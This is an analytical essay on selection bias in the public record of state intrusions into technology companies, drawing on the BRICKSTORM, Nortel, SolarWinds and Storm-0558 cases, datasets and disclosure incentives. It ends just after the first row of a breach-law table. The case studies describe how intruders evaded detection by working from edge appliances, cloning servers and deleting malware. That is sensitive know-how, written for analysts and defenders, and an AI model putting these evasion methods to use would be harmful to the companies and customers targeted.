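# Selection bias in the public record of state intrusions into technology companies

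## How an intrusion becomes a public case

Governments break into technology companies to steal source code and product designs, or to reach the companies' customers. The public learns of some of these break-ins, often many months later, and never learns of others. The known cases probably differ systematically from all the cases that occurred, a problem called selection bias. Security planners use the known cases to judge how often intruders use a given method of attack, how long they stay before anyone notices and which defences stop them, so any bias in the known cases also biases those judgements.

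A state intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems by a government or a group working for one. Such a group can be hard to tell from an ordinary criminal gang. For example, *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp) reports that the FBI found that a unit of Russian military intelligence gave tasks to cyber criminals. Technology companies make software or hardware, rent out computing over the internet (cloud companies) or build AI models. The public record is everything openly published about state intrusions, from a company's own statement to a dataset that a university compiles years later.

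### Sources of the public record

Companies publish some of the public record themselves, in regulatory filings, notices to customers and blog posts. Security companies and other investigators publish threat reports, which describe an intruder's activity and methods, often in enough technical detail for other defenders to search their own networks for the same traces. Firms that sell incident response (the investigation and clean-up of intrusions) also publish annual statistics on their cases, such as the share that began with a phishing email, but these seldom name victims.

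Governments contribute indictments, which charge named people with crimes, and advisories, which warn defenders about a group's methods. Officials sometimes release the two together. In September 2024, Estonia publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for breaking into three of its ministries in November 2020, timing the statement to coincide with an advisory from allied governments and criminal charges in the United States. Leaks supply documents or data that the owner meant to keep private. Journalists add what officials and employees tell them, often on condition of anonymity.

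The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, records who disclosed each case. Of the 895 operations it recorded in 2023, victims disclosed 264, security companies 212, the attackers themselves 189 and authorities in the victim's country 148 (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024, *2023 Cyber Activity Balance*). These totals include extortion and political activism as well as espionage, and only 113 of the operations hit what the project classes as corporate targets. Security companies disclosed a larger share, 60 percent, of the cases in which an intruder took control of a system and made no further visible use of it. Espionage against a software maker often looks like this from outside, so the public record of it probably depends heavily on what security companies find and choose to publish.

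Datasets come last because their compilers draw on all the other sources. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Its second version contains 433 incidents, 61 percent of them espionage, and each entry includes a news article and a technical report, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists publicly known operations since 2005 whose perpetrators appear to have links to a state. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, publishes *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025), which concentrates on state actions, espionage and attacks that cost more than a million dollars. The Council drew on the CSIS list to build its tracker, so a case that appears in both may not have two independent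 confirmations.

According to its *Methodology*, EuRepoC includes an incident only if someone has reported it publicly and it violated the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The incident must also have a political dimension or have struck critical infrastructure. A theft of source code from a technology company therefore qualifies if investigators tie it to a foreign intelligence service. If no culprit is named, the theft may not qualify unless the company counts as critical infrastructure or politicians take the matter up.

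*The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, describes a newer, broader database of 16,382 events since 2014. The database includes only events with a discernible effect and an identifiable victim, which excludes every intrusion that failed. Criminals account for 74.5 percent of the events, so anyone who studies state intrusions has to separate out the criminal cases first.

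### One invented intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into the network of Northmere Software, an invented company with 600 employees that sells payroll programs to large businesses.

Before an intrusion can become a public case, someone must detect it. A Northmere employee might notice a login from an unusual location, or a security company or the police might warn the company. Oppenheimer (2024) argues in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* that undetected attacks probably resemble the reported ones that took longest to discover.

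A company that detects an intrusion but does not investigate it learns little about it. Northmere's two system administrators might find an unfamiliar program on a server, wipe the machine and change the passwords. That would remove the intruder but also most of the evidence, and nobody would learn that a state was involved. If the company instead hires an incident-response firm, the firm's investigators copy disks, read the activity logs and work out how the intruder got in and where they went next.

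The investigators may then attempt attribution, which means judging who carried out the intrusion. They compare the malware, the servers it contacted and the intruder's working habits with those of known groups. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that intruders plant false clues, use publicly available malware and share code with allies. First answers can also be wrong. A terrorist-affiliated group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate was initially suspected of the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, and it emerged only months later that French intelligence suspected the Russian services. In 2022 and 2023, analysts mostly took the members of NoName057(16), a group that floods websites with traffic, for independent pro-Russian activists. In December 2025 the United States and its partners issued a joint advisory tracing the group to an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin.

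Nobody had publicly named an initiator for 35 percent of the operations that EuRepoC recorded in 2023. Attackers' own claims made up 45 percent of the attributions it collected. Intelligence services have little reason to claim their operations, so Northmere's chances of a public attribution are probably lower than the overall figures suggest. Its location also matters. Bund and colleagues found that the German government publicly attributed 2 of the 59 incidents against targets in Germany, or 3 percent, compared with 11 percent for the American government and 17 percent for the British.

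Next, somebody has to disclose the case. Northmere's directors may conclude that no law obliges them to publish, and a confidentiality agreement may bind the response firm. A disclosure may also leave out facts that a researcher needs. When a breach of Collins Aerospace software disrupted at least seven European airports in September 2025, the company at first reported a "cyber-related disruption", and the EU's cybersecurity agency later confirmed a ransomware attack (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger 2026, *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*). The delay before disclosure also varies by type of operation. In EuRepoC's 2023 data, disruptive and ransomware operations became public within two to three months of the initial access on average, while data theft took 7.7 months and control of a system without further misuse took 12.8. A researcher who counts the year's cases in December will therefore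 miss a larger share of the last two types than of disruptive and ransomware operations, even among cases that eventually become public.

Finally, a dataset's compiler has to find the case and record it correctly. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that its tracker over-reports countries where English is widely spoken or where security companies publish in English. If Northmere were Korean and its only notice were in Korean, the tracker's compilers might never see it. Compilers can also enter one intrusion twice if they don't know that different names refer to the same hackers. The Council's *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* lists nine names for whoever hacked the Democratic National Committee, among them APT 28, Fancy Bear and Strontium.

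EuRepoC might also cover the intrusion into Northmere only as part of a larger entry. Reports on Chinese operations often describe a campaign against the many users of one flawed product. EuRepoC then records a single operation and lists broad sectors instead of named victims, so the entry would be correct but would not mention Northmere.

### The inclusion probability

The inclusion probability is the chance that an intrusion of a given kind ends up in the public record. To become a public case of state intrusion, a break-in has to pass every stage, so the chance is a product:

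P(public) = P(detected) × P(investigated, given detected) × P(attributed to a state, given investigated) × P(disclosed, given attributed)

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that companies detect half of all intrusions like Northmere's and investigate 80 percent of the ones they detect. Investigators trace half of those to a state, and someone discloses 40 percent of the traced cases. Then

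0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

Each of the four stages lets through at least 40 percent of the intrusions that reach it, but only 8 percent pass all four and become public. A dataset may also miss some public cases. If it includes three quarters of them, it covers 6 percent of all intrusions.

Each probability in the product after the first is conditional on the earlier stages, so an average over all intrusions is a poor substitute. For example, companies might disclose 40 percent of all the intrusions they investigate but a quite different share of those they have traced to a foreign government. The stages can also happen in a different order. In 2025 the German government attributed a break-in at the country's air traffic control operator to a Russian state group, but press reports had pointed to Russia soon after the intrusion in August 2024. The product holds for any order, provided that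 each probability is conditional on what has already happened.

At the disclosure stage, the victim, a security company or a government can make a case public. If each published 15 percent of cases independently, the chance that at least one of them published a given case would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39. In practice their decisions are linked. A police request for silence, for example, can stop all three, and shared reasons like this lower the combined chance.

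### Noise, undercounting and bias

How much the missing cases distort the public record depends on why they are missing. In another illustrative set of 1,000 state intrusions, half are loud, meaning the intruders move fast and trip alarms, and half are quiet.

Someone who draws 20 of the 1,000 at random should expect 10 quiet ones, but will usually get anywhere from 6 to 14, or 30 to 70 percent. With 80 random draws, the range narrows, and the quiet share will usually lie between 39 and 61 percent.

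If all 1,000 intrusions, loud or quiet, had the same 0.08 probability of becoming public, about 80 would, around 40 of each kind. The public record would understate the total by a factor of 12.5, but it would still be representative, so its shares and averages would be about right.

The third possibility is that the gaps depend on the thing being measured. Suppose that companies detect 90 percent of loud intrusions and 10 percent of quiet ones, with the other three stages unchanged. Companies still detect half of all intrusions and 80 cases still become public, but most of them are now loud.

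| Illustration | Loud | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that occurred | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Public cases | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Share of public cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Days the intruder stayed | 10 | 300 | 155 in truth, 39 in the record |

Quiet intrusions are half of what occurred and a tenth of what the public sees, and the average stay shrinks from 155 days to 39. Extra data does not help. Ten times as many intrusions would give 720 loud cases and 80 quiet ones, which is the same 10 percent with a narrower margin of error around it. The rule behind the table is short:

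observed odds (quiet to loud) = true odds × inclusion probability of quiet ÷ inclusion probability of loud

If both kinds of intrusion are equally likely to pass a stage, that stage cancels out of the ratio of their inclusion probabilities. To correct a share, a researcher needs only this ratio, not the probabilities themselves.

The makeup of a dataset can shift when its compilers change how they collect events. In 2025 the Maryland team added automated monitoring of news in more than 65 languages. The American share of recorded events was 48.8 percent for 2014 to 2024 and 36.9 percent from 2025 onward. Harry and colleagues think better coverage is a more plausible explanation for the drop than a change in the attacks. The comparison is between different years, so it cannot fully rule out such a change.

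The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset offers a second example. When it grew from 266 incidents to 433, the share that ended in a concession by the target fell from 4.5 to 2.8 percent, which is about 12 incidents in each version. One would expect this if cases with visible political results had been the easiest to find the first time. The larger version also covers a longer period and uses rebuilt data, which may account for part of the change.

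### How the same filters exaggerate

When some intrusions are less likely than others to become public, analysts can overestimate the more visible kind. If an analyst knew the average inclusion probability in the table and multiplied the number of public cases of each kind by 12.5 to compensate, the result would be 900 loud intrusions and 100 quiet ones. The total would be exactly right, but the loud figure would be 80 percent too high and the quiet one 80 percent too low.

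Attackers also inflate the record, because their claims can be false or overlap. Extortion gangs advertise their break-ins to put pressure on victims, and activists want to look dangerous. In 2023 two ransomware gangs claimed the same hack of Sony. Governments and newspapers sometimes repeat inflated claims. After a group called Anonymous Sudan flooded French government networks with traffic in 2024, the prime minister's office described an attack of "unprecedented intensity", but later press reports cited an unnamed source in the French cybersecurity agency who considered that an exaggeration. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue in *A tale of two cybers* that security companies have commercial reasons to dramatise some threats and ignore others. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) complained about the large amount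 of hyperbolic writing on cyber threats that rested on limited observations.

Low counts need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Russian groups in Europe favour visible disruption, while Chinese groups work covertly. Only 4 of the 34 operations that EuRepoC attributed to China in 2025 targeted EU member states. Bendiek and colleagues think that missing disclosures and attributions probably mask many more victims of Chinese operations, though they allow that China may be holding back in Europe. Choosing between these explanations would require an estimate of how likely a Chinese intrusion in Europe is to become public.

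## Intrusions that are never discovered

Detection, the first stage, depends on what the defender can observe and what traces the intruder leaves. State intruders who want to stay for years tend to pick devices and methods that leave few traces.

### What exposes an intruder and what hides one

Many organisations run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers. It records which programs run on a machine and alerts the security team when one behaves oddly, for example by reading the file where the system stores passwords. Investigators can also use logs of logins, network connections and file access to work out what an intruder did months earlier.

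Other intrusions are discovered because of something the intruder does. Security companies publish the fingerprints of malicious files and the addresses of the servers that control them, so a group that uses the same file or server against two victims risks exposing both intrusions. Intruders also make mistakes, such as logging in while the account's real owner is on holiday. A customer, the police or a security company may also warn the victim.

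Intruders can evade most detection. Edge appliances, such as VPN gateways and firewalls, usually cannot run endpoint detection and response software, so an intruder can work from one without setting off an alert. A login with a valid stolen password looks like the employee's own. Intruders can also delete their malware afterwards, which removes that evidence from the machine. Organisations delete old logs to save space, so if a company keeps its logs for 90 days and the intruder got in 200 days ago, the record of the entry no longer exists.

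### BRICKSTORM

In 2025, Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, investigated a campaign that combined all of these methods. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions into American law firms, outsourcing companies, technology companies and providers of online software. It attributes the campaign to UNC5221, Mandiant's label for a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups. BRICKSTORM is the group's main backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a system at will.

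The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances and on VMware vCenter, which manages an organisation's virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). EDR does not run on these systems, and companies often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. In multiple cases the intruders started on a network appliance, where their malware probably captured passwords, and then logged in to vCenter with valid credentials.

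From vCenter, the intruders could copy an entire server without alerting the security software on it. In at least two cases they cloned important machines such as the domain controller, which holds the password database for a company's staff. They never switched the clone on, so its security software never ran, and they could take the database from the copied disk. In one log that Mandiant published, 28 minutes passed between the command to clone a domain controller and the command to destroy the copy. In another, the intruders created an administrator account, installed BRICKSTORM and deleted the account in under 13 minutes.

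They stole source code in an equally unremarkable way. In multiple cases they logged in to the victim's internal code-hosting site with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP archives, as a programmer setting up a new laptop might.

Mandiant never saw the group use the same control domain (the web address that malware contacts for instructions) against two victims, and never saw the same malware sample twice. Yoder and colleagues published three file fingerprints anyway, but warned that searching for exact matches would probably find nothing. After one victim had begun its incident response, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on its vCenter server. A timer kept that copy silent until a date months later, when the investigators might well have left.

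In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM before anyone looked for it, and investigators found it only in backup images (earlier copies of a system's disk). Without those images, they would have found a clean appliance. The vCenter logs might still have shown a cloned server, and the firewall logs might have shown an appliance contacting an unfamiliar address. But the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, longer than many victims kept their logs. The code theft would have looked like an authorised user downloading files. A victim would have found nothing wrong unless it already had reason for suspicion, and even then it might have concluded only that someone had broken in, without the malware to connect the break-in to BRICKSTORM.

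Backups expire too. Suppose a company kept its backups for 90 days and an intruder deleted the malware on 1 March. By the end of May, no remaining backup would have contained it. When Mandiant published its detection rules in September, the company could have run them on every disk it owned and found nothing.

The rules match features of BRICKSTORM's code rather than an exact file, and Mandiant knows of multiple customers who found the backdoor by running them across stored backups. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, predicted that more organisations would find active and past compromises, according to CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign*. The researchers also told reporters that the intruders had used their first victims to reach those companies' customers, many of whom did not yet know it. The number of known victims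 therefore depends partly on which organisations searched and how far back their backups went.

### Nortel, SolarWinds and Storm-0558

Nortel Networks, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, was once among the world's largest companies. Intruders had access to its computers from about 2000 and used seven executives' passwords, including the chief executive's, according to CTV News' *Hackers had widespread access to Nortel's network*. Canada's intelligence service may have noticed even earlier. Michel Juneau-Katsuya, who ran its Asia-Pacific unit, says in Magzter's *The Nortel Job* that the service told Nortel's executives someone was stealing their intellectual property, but "they didn't do anything".

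*Did a Chinese Hack Kill Canada's Greatest Tech Company* (Pearson, 2020) reports that close to 800 Nortel documents, some containing source code, began arriving in China on a Saturday in April 2004. The sender appeared to be the chief executive. Nortel discovered the breach that year because an employee noticed an executive's unusual downloads (Rashid, 2012). Downloads of the same technical files through an engineer's account would probably have attracted less attention.

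Nortel did little in response beyond changing the seven passwords, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000*. In 2009 Brian Shields, who had led the internal investigation, found rootkits (programs that hide deep in an operating system) sending email and other data from company laptops to servers near Beijing. The 2004 discovery had therefore exposed only part of the intrusion. Much of this history relies on what Shields told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2012. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) quotes a security consultant who cautioned against assuming that the hackers were Chinese.

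The SolarWinds intrusion went unrecognised even though several organisations saw parts of it. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a lawsuit that intruders entered the company's VPN in January 2019 with stolen credentials and a device that SolarWinds did not manage. From November 2019 they inserted malicious code into Orion, and SolarWinds later sent the code to customers in Orion. The United States blames Russian intelligence for the operation.

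In May 2020 security staff at the US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a trial copy of Orion but did not understand it, according to Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*, which relays reporting by *Wired*. ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians* describes an allegation that a government agency warned SolarWinds the same month and that the company failed to find the cause. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recounts that in September the company's staff saw their own Orion server contact a domain the intruders controlled. Six days later their software blocked a program the server had downloaded. The SEC cited a message from October 2020 in which a SolarWinds employee said he had "lied" to a customer who asked whether the company had seen similar attacks, according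 to the law firm Alston & Bird (2023).

Despite these sightings, the operation stayed hidden until the security company FireEye exposed it, following an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, called it a "severity-zero alert" in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, apparently meaning it ranked at the bottom of the scale. Someone asked the employee anyway, and he had not registered the second phone.

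FireEye now knew it had an intruder but not how the intruder had got in. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. According to The Record, they examined 4,000 executable files and converted millions of lines of code back into readable form before they found the backdoor in Orion. Mandia says in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* that the intruders were sometimes active for only two or three hours before going quiet for a week. If they had not needed to register a phone, FireEye might have missed them for much longer. A victim with fewer investigators might have removed them without ever suspecting Orion.

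The operation compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, yet The Washington Times (2021) reports that federal cybersecurity officials did not know about it until FireEye found it. Having so many victims probably made discovery more likely. If each victim had an independent 1 percent chance of recognising the intrusion, an operation against 100 victims would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of being discovered, compared with 1 percent for an operation against a single company. Real victims often use the same security products and may all miss the same intrusion, which lowers the chance of discovery. Even so, wide campaigns that reuse their methods are probably overrepresented in the public record compared with thefts from a single company using custom-made tools. When a group never reuses a domain or a file, as in BRICKSTORM, one victim's discovery is also less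 likely to expose the others.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to China, began reading email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, which let it forge valid digital passes for essentially any Exchange Online account. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The forged passes worked directly on Microsoft's servers, so endpoint detection software on the victims' own computers would probably not have helped.

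The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its key. The department had bought a premium licence that included a log of access to mailboxes, and its staff had used the log to build an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual activity. On 16 June the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Few if any of the other victims had paid for the same log. The Board also heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

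Once Microsoft had identified and revoked the key, it could treat every further use of it as hostile and search its own records for victims. Most victims could not check for themselves, because Microsoft could give past mailbox logs only to customers who had held the premium licence at the time. Microsoft initially told the US Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed its data on 21 June, but logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft dated the start of the whole operation to 15 May, about a month before the State Department discovered it, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft's published dates relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

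Someone must have stolen the signing key, but nobody has found a record of the theft. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about how it happened. The company suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through an engineer's compromised device, but it had no direct evidence. If the group had never used the key, the theft would probably have gone undiscovered.

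### What delays suggest about the missing attacks

Oppenheimer infers what undiscovered attacks look like from how long known attacks took to surface. He argues that social scientists usually either treat missing attacks as if they did not exist or assume that the reported attacks represent them. He compares the problem to counts of war casualties and human rights violations, which also miss some events. Some attacks are easy to see or are claimed by the attackers, while others surface slowly or come from attackers who want to stay hidden.

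He built on existing datasets of cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He added the date of each attack, the date the media first reported it, and characteristics of the attackers and their techniques.

He then analysed the delays with survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, an attack "survives" for as long as it stays out of public view. The models estimate how the hazard, the chance that a still-secret attack becomes public in the next short period, varies with the kind of attack.

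Types of intrusion that take longer to surface make up a larger share of hidden cases than of all cases. In an invented example, 100 disruptive attacks each have a 20 percent chance of surfacing in any month that they are still secret, and 100 thefts of information each have a 5 percent chance. After a year, about 7 of the disruptive attacks and 54 of the thefts are still secret. Thefts were half of all the attacks but are about 89 percent of the hidden ones.

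Oppenheimer found that how long an attack takes to surface depends on whether the attacker is a state. It also depends on whether the attack targets the confidentiality of information, its integrity (whether anyone has altered it) or its availability. He concludes that attacks missing from the public record are least likely to come from non-state actors or to target availability. EuRepoC's 2023 figures, in which data theft surfaced much more slowly than disruption, fit this conclusion. When a state steals source code from a technology company, both the type of attacker and the type of attack are linked to longer delays.

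Oppenheimer applies the result to a debate about restraint, meaning how far states hold back in cyberspace. Theories of cyber coercion and relative capabilities depend on measuring restraint accurately. If states' quieter operations are disproportionately missing from the public record, a low count of attacks may reflect good concealment rather than restraint, so he doubts that researchers have measured restraint correctly.

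This inference assumes that the missing attacks resemble the slowest known ones, because an attack that never surfaces has no delay to measure. Some missing attacks may be quite different. An intruder could copy one repository in an afternoon and never return, and the victim's logs could expire before anyone checked them. Nobody would find that theft, even though it has little in common with a long espionage campaign. The data also cover attacks involving five governments, so applying the result to private companies requires a further assumption. Finally, the delay is measured up to the first media report, so it combines slow detection with slow disclosure. A victim that discovers an intrusion within a week but keeps quiet for a year can't be distinguished in such data from one that takes the whole year to discover it.

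### Whether most intrusions are found eventually

Some evidence suggests that most intrusions are eventually discovered, though slowly. Nortel's investigators found rootkits nine years after the intruders first got in. FireEye's discovery exposed about 100 other victims, and Mandiant's detection rules identified malware in old backups.

Researchers can correct incident counts for reporting delays, but the correction leaves out incidents that are never reported. Sangari and Dallal, who model incidents for the insurance industry, estimated the distribution of reporting delays and used it to adjust recent counts. The reported counts suggested that incidents had declined in recent months, but the adjusted counts showed an increase.

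The share of intrusions that are eventually discovered depends largely on how the chance of discovery changes after the intruder leaves. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering an intrusion it has not yet found. If that chance never changed, about 95 percent of intrusions would be discovered within five years. Now suppose the intruder deletes the malware and leaves after 12 months. The monthly chance falls to 2 percent for the next six months, while old logs and backups survive, and then to zero. About 48 percent of intrusions (0.95¹² × 0.98⁶) would then never be discovered. A researcher who looked only at discoveries made within a year of the intrusion could not tell the two cases apart, because the monthly odds are the same during that year.

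BRICKSTORM is closer to the second version, since the intruders sometimes deleted their malware and the victims' logs had often expired. Other evidence can also reopen old cases, such as traces of earlier victims on a seized server. In the Storm-0558 case, investigators obtained a disk image of a server the intruders had rented, and the State Department used it to identify one more compromised account.

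Late discoveries prove that intrusions can stay hidden for years. Nortel's intrusion was about three years old in 2003 but had not been discovered, so no count of known intrusions could have included it. There is no reason to think that every such case has now surfaced, but late discoveries do not show how many remain hidden. For example, 1,000 intrusions of which 80 percent eventually surface would produce 800 known cases, and so would 8,000 intrusions of which 10 percent surface. If the delays before discovery followed the same pattern in both scenarios, the public record would look the same, including its share of late discoveries.

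The Nortel, SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions are well documented because someone eventually found them, by luck, and investigators or journalists pursued the details. These cases therefore cannot show how often intrusions go undiscovered. Farrell (2013), in *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk*, discusses a remark by one of the architects of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, that the most elegant attacks work best when the victim never learns of them. Farrell infers that many of the most interesting attacks may never be known, but adds that public information cannot establish how far the remark is true. Estimating *s* would require evidence that does not depend on the victim noticing the intrusion, such as an intruder's own leaked documents.

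## Intrusions that companies discover but do not disclose

A company that finds an intruder can tell its customers, the police, a regulator or the public. Only the last choice adds directly to the public record. If the company warns customers under a confidentiality agreement, or tells an agency that keeps the information secret, researchers will learn of the case only through a leak or a later investigation.

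### Reasons for silence and reasons to speak

Northmere, the invented payroll company, promises its clients to keep wage data safe, and if it disclosed a breach, a rival's sales staff could bring it up for years. Investors may also sell their shares. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that returns fell and selling increased when companies first disclosed a hack, although the reaction was short-lived. Almost every known data breach in the United States leads to litigation, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018), so a company that successfully hides a breach avoids the courts.

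Companies also stay silent for reasons related to the investigation. Intruders who learn from an announcement that they have been found may destroy evidence before the investigators finish. Police and intelligence agencies sometimes ask victims to wait. It can also take months to work out what the intruders copied, and directors are reluctant to announce a theft when they may have to revise their account of it later.

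Companies also have reasons to disclose an intrusion. The law may require it, or customers may need a warning so that they can protect themselves. Managers may also expect the intrusion to become public anyway. By announcing it first, the company chooses the timing and wording and avoids accusations of a cover-up.

A simple inequality shows how much the last reason depends on the thief. Suppose that disclosure costs a company D, that a company exposed by someone else pays D plus a penalty C for its concealment, and that p is the chance of exposure. Silence is cheaper on average whenever

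p < D ÷ (D + C)

If disclosing an intrusion costs a company $10 million and being caught concealing it would add another $30 million, silence saves money on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Criminals who steal card numbers sell them, and banks can trace the resulting fraud back to the shop. The American retailer Target disclosed the theft of 40 million customers' card details in 2013 only after third parties had discovered it. An intelligence service that copies source code has no reason to sell it, so the chance of exposure is usually much lower.

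### What the stock market suggests about withheld attacks

Amir and colleagues tried to measure how much American public companies hide about cyberattacks. They combined two databases and obtained 276 attacks at 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it or at the same time. The researchers classified 47 as withheld because the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it. In the other 86, the company called the attack immaterial after it came out, or ignored the reports.

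The researchers then compared share prices, adjusted for overall market movement. After a disclosed attack, a company's shares fell 0.33 percent within three trading days, a drop too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.72 percent within 30. After a withheld attack, they fell 1.47 percent and 3.56 percent over the same periods.

To interpret the gap, they used a model by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye. Investors know that a silent company may be hiding something, so they mark its shares down a little in advance. The markdown equals *q*, the probability they give to concealment, times the average damage of the attacks that companies hide. A manager whose attack would cost less than this markdown gains by disclosing it, and a manager whose attack would cost more gains by keeping quiet. The threshold between the two is therefore

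threshold = q × average damage of hidden attacks

Nobody can observe the threshold directly. Amir and colleagues assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, which makes the threshold twice the average disclosed loss. For the 30-day figures this gives

q = (2 × 0.72) ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.40

On these assumptions, managers disclose attacks only once investors see about a 40 percent chance that the company is hiding one. Without the assumption of an even spread, the estimate could be as low as 20 percent. Using the companies' own damage figures, which exist for only 32 of the disclosed and withheld attacks, raises it to 69 percent.

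The conclusion that companies withhold their worse attacks is plausible, but the study has its own selection problem, because the only withheld attacks it includes are those that outsiders later found. Suppose companies hide 100 mild attacks and 100 severe ones, and outsiders find 5 of the mild ones and 40 of the severe ones. A researcher would see 45 withheld attacks, 89 percent of them severe, even though companies had hidden equal numbers of each. Investors may also punish the concealment itself. Among companies that had published a damage figure, those that withheld an attack lost about 2.3 percentage points more than the damage explained, although that estimate is imprecise.

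The study also reveals little about espionage. One of its measures of severity, an index from 0 to 10, is based on the type of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach, so the theft of a chip design without customer records might score very low. High-tech companies made up 22 percent of the disclosed cases and 9 percent of the withheld ones. This is only weak evidence that they are more open than others, because 9 percent is about four of the 47 withheld cases, and the category includes drug makers. High-tech firms may disclose more because they fear lawsuits, or they may find intruders sooner.

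Some evidence suggests that legal duties reduce withholding. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the state attorney general of certain breaches withheld 11.8 percent of attacks, compared with 19 percent elsewhere. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in the withheld cases. Managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure was left to their judgement.

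### What lawyers keep out of the file

Even a company that eventually discloses an intrusion may have few written records of it. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work-product immunity). If either protection covers an investigator's report, customers who sue the company usually cannot obtain it, so companies have their lawyers hire the investigators. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) reports that companies that suspect an intrusion increasingly call a lawyer first, often one who advertises as a "breach coach" and coordinates everyone else.

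Courts do not always let companies withhold investigators' reports from the people suing them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give Mandiant's report on its 2019 breach to customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Such rulings give lawyers a reason to keep detail out of reports or to have none written.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe how lawyers limit what is written down and shared about a breach. They interviewed people from every part of the breach-response business, including company security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers (Baker 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*). Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, because a plaintiff could present the recommendations as a list of what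 the company had neglected. They also limit direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, restrict who inside the company may see the findings, and sometimes ask for no written report at all. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that lawyers often harm the long-term security of their own clients and of society.

Interviews show that these practices exist and why lawyers adopt them, but they cannot establish how often a particular fact is withheld. The effect on the public record is probably uneven. A finding that a foreign intelligence service was responsible can help a company's defence, since few people expect a payroll firm to keep out professional spies. Lawyers have more reason to suppress a finding that does not help, such as that the intruders used a password shared by six administrators. Disclosed cases may therefore describe the attackers more fully than the weakness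 they exploited.

Companies still leave some intrusions undisclosed despite new reporting duties. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies preparing for mandatory reporting to assess incidents as part of "a privileged internal investigation." Their lawyers can then decide which facts to report and which to keep in the privileged file.

### What the law required in late 2026

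Most breach laws protect people whose personal data is stolen. California, for example, requires companies to notify affected residents and, if there are more than 500, the state's attorney general. The theft of only source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) does not trigger such a law. Six newer sets of rules come closer to covering these thefts.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does theft of source code count? | Does theft of model weights count? | Who receives the report |
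|---|---|---|---|---|
| US SEC, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | In force | If material to investors | If material to investors | The public |
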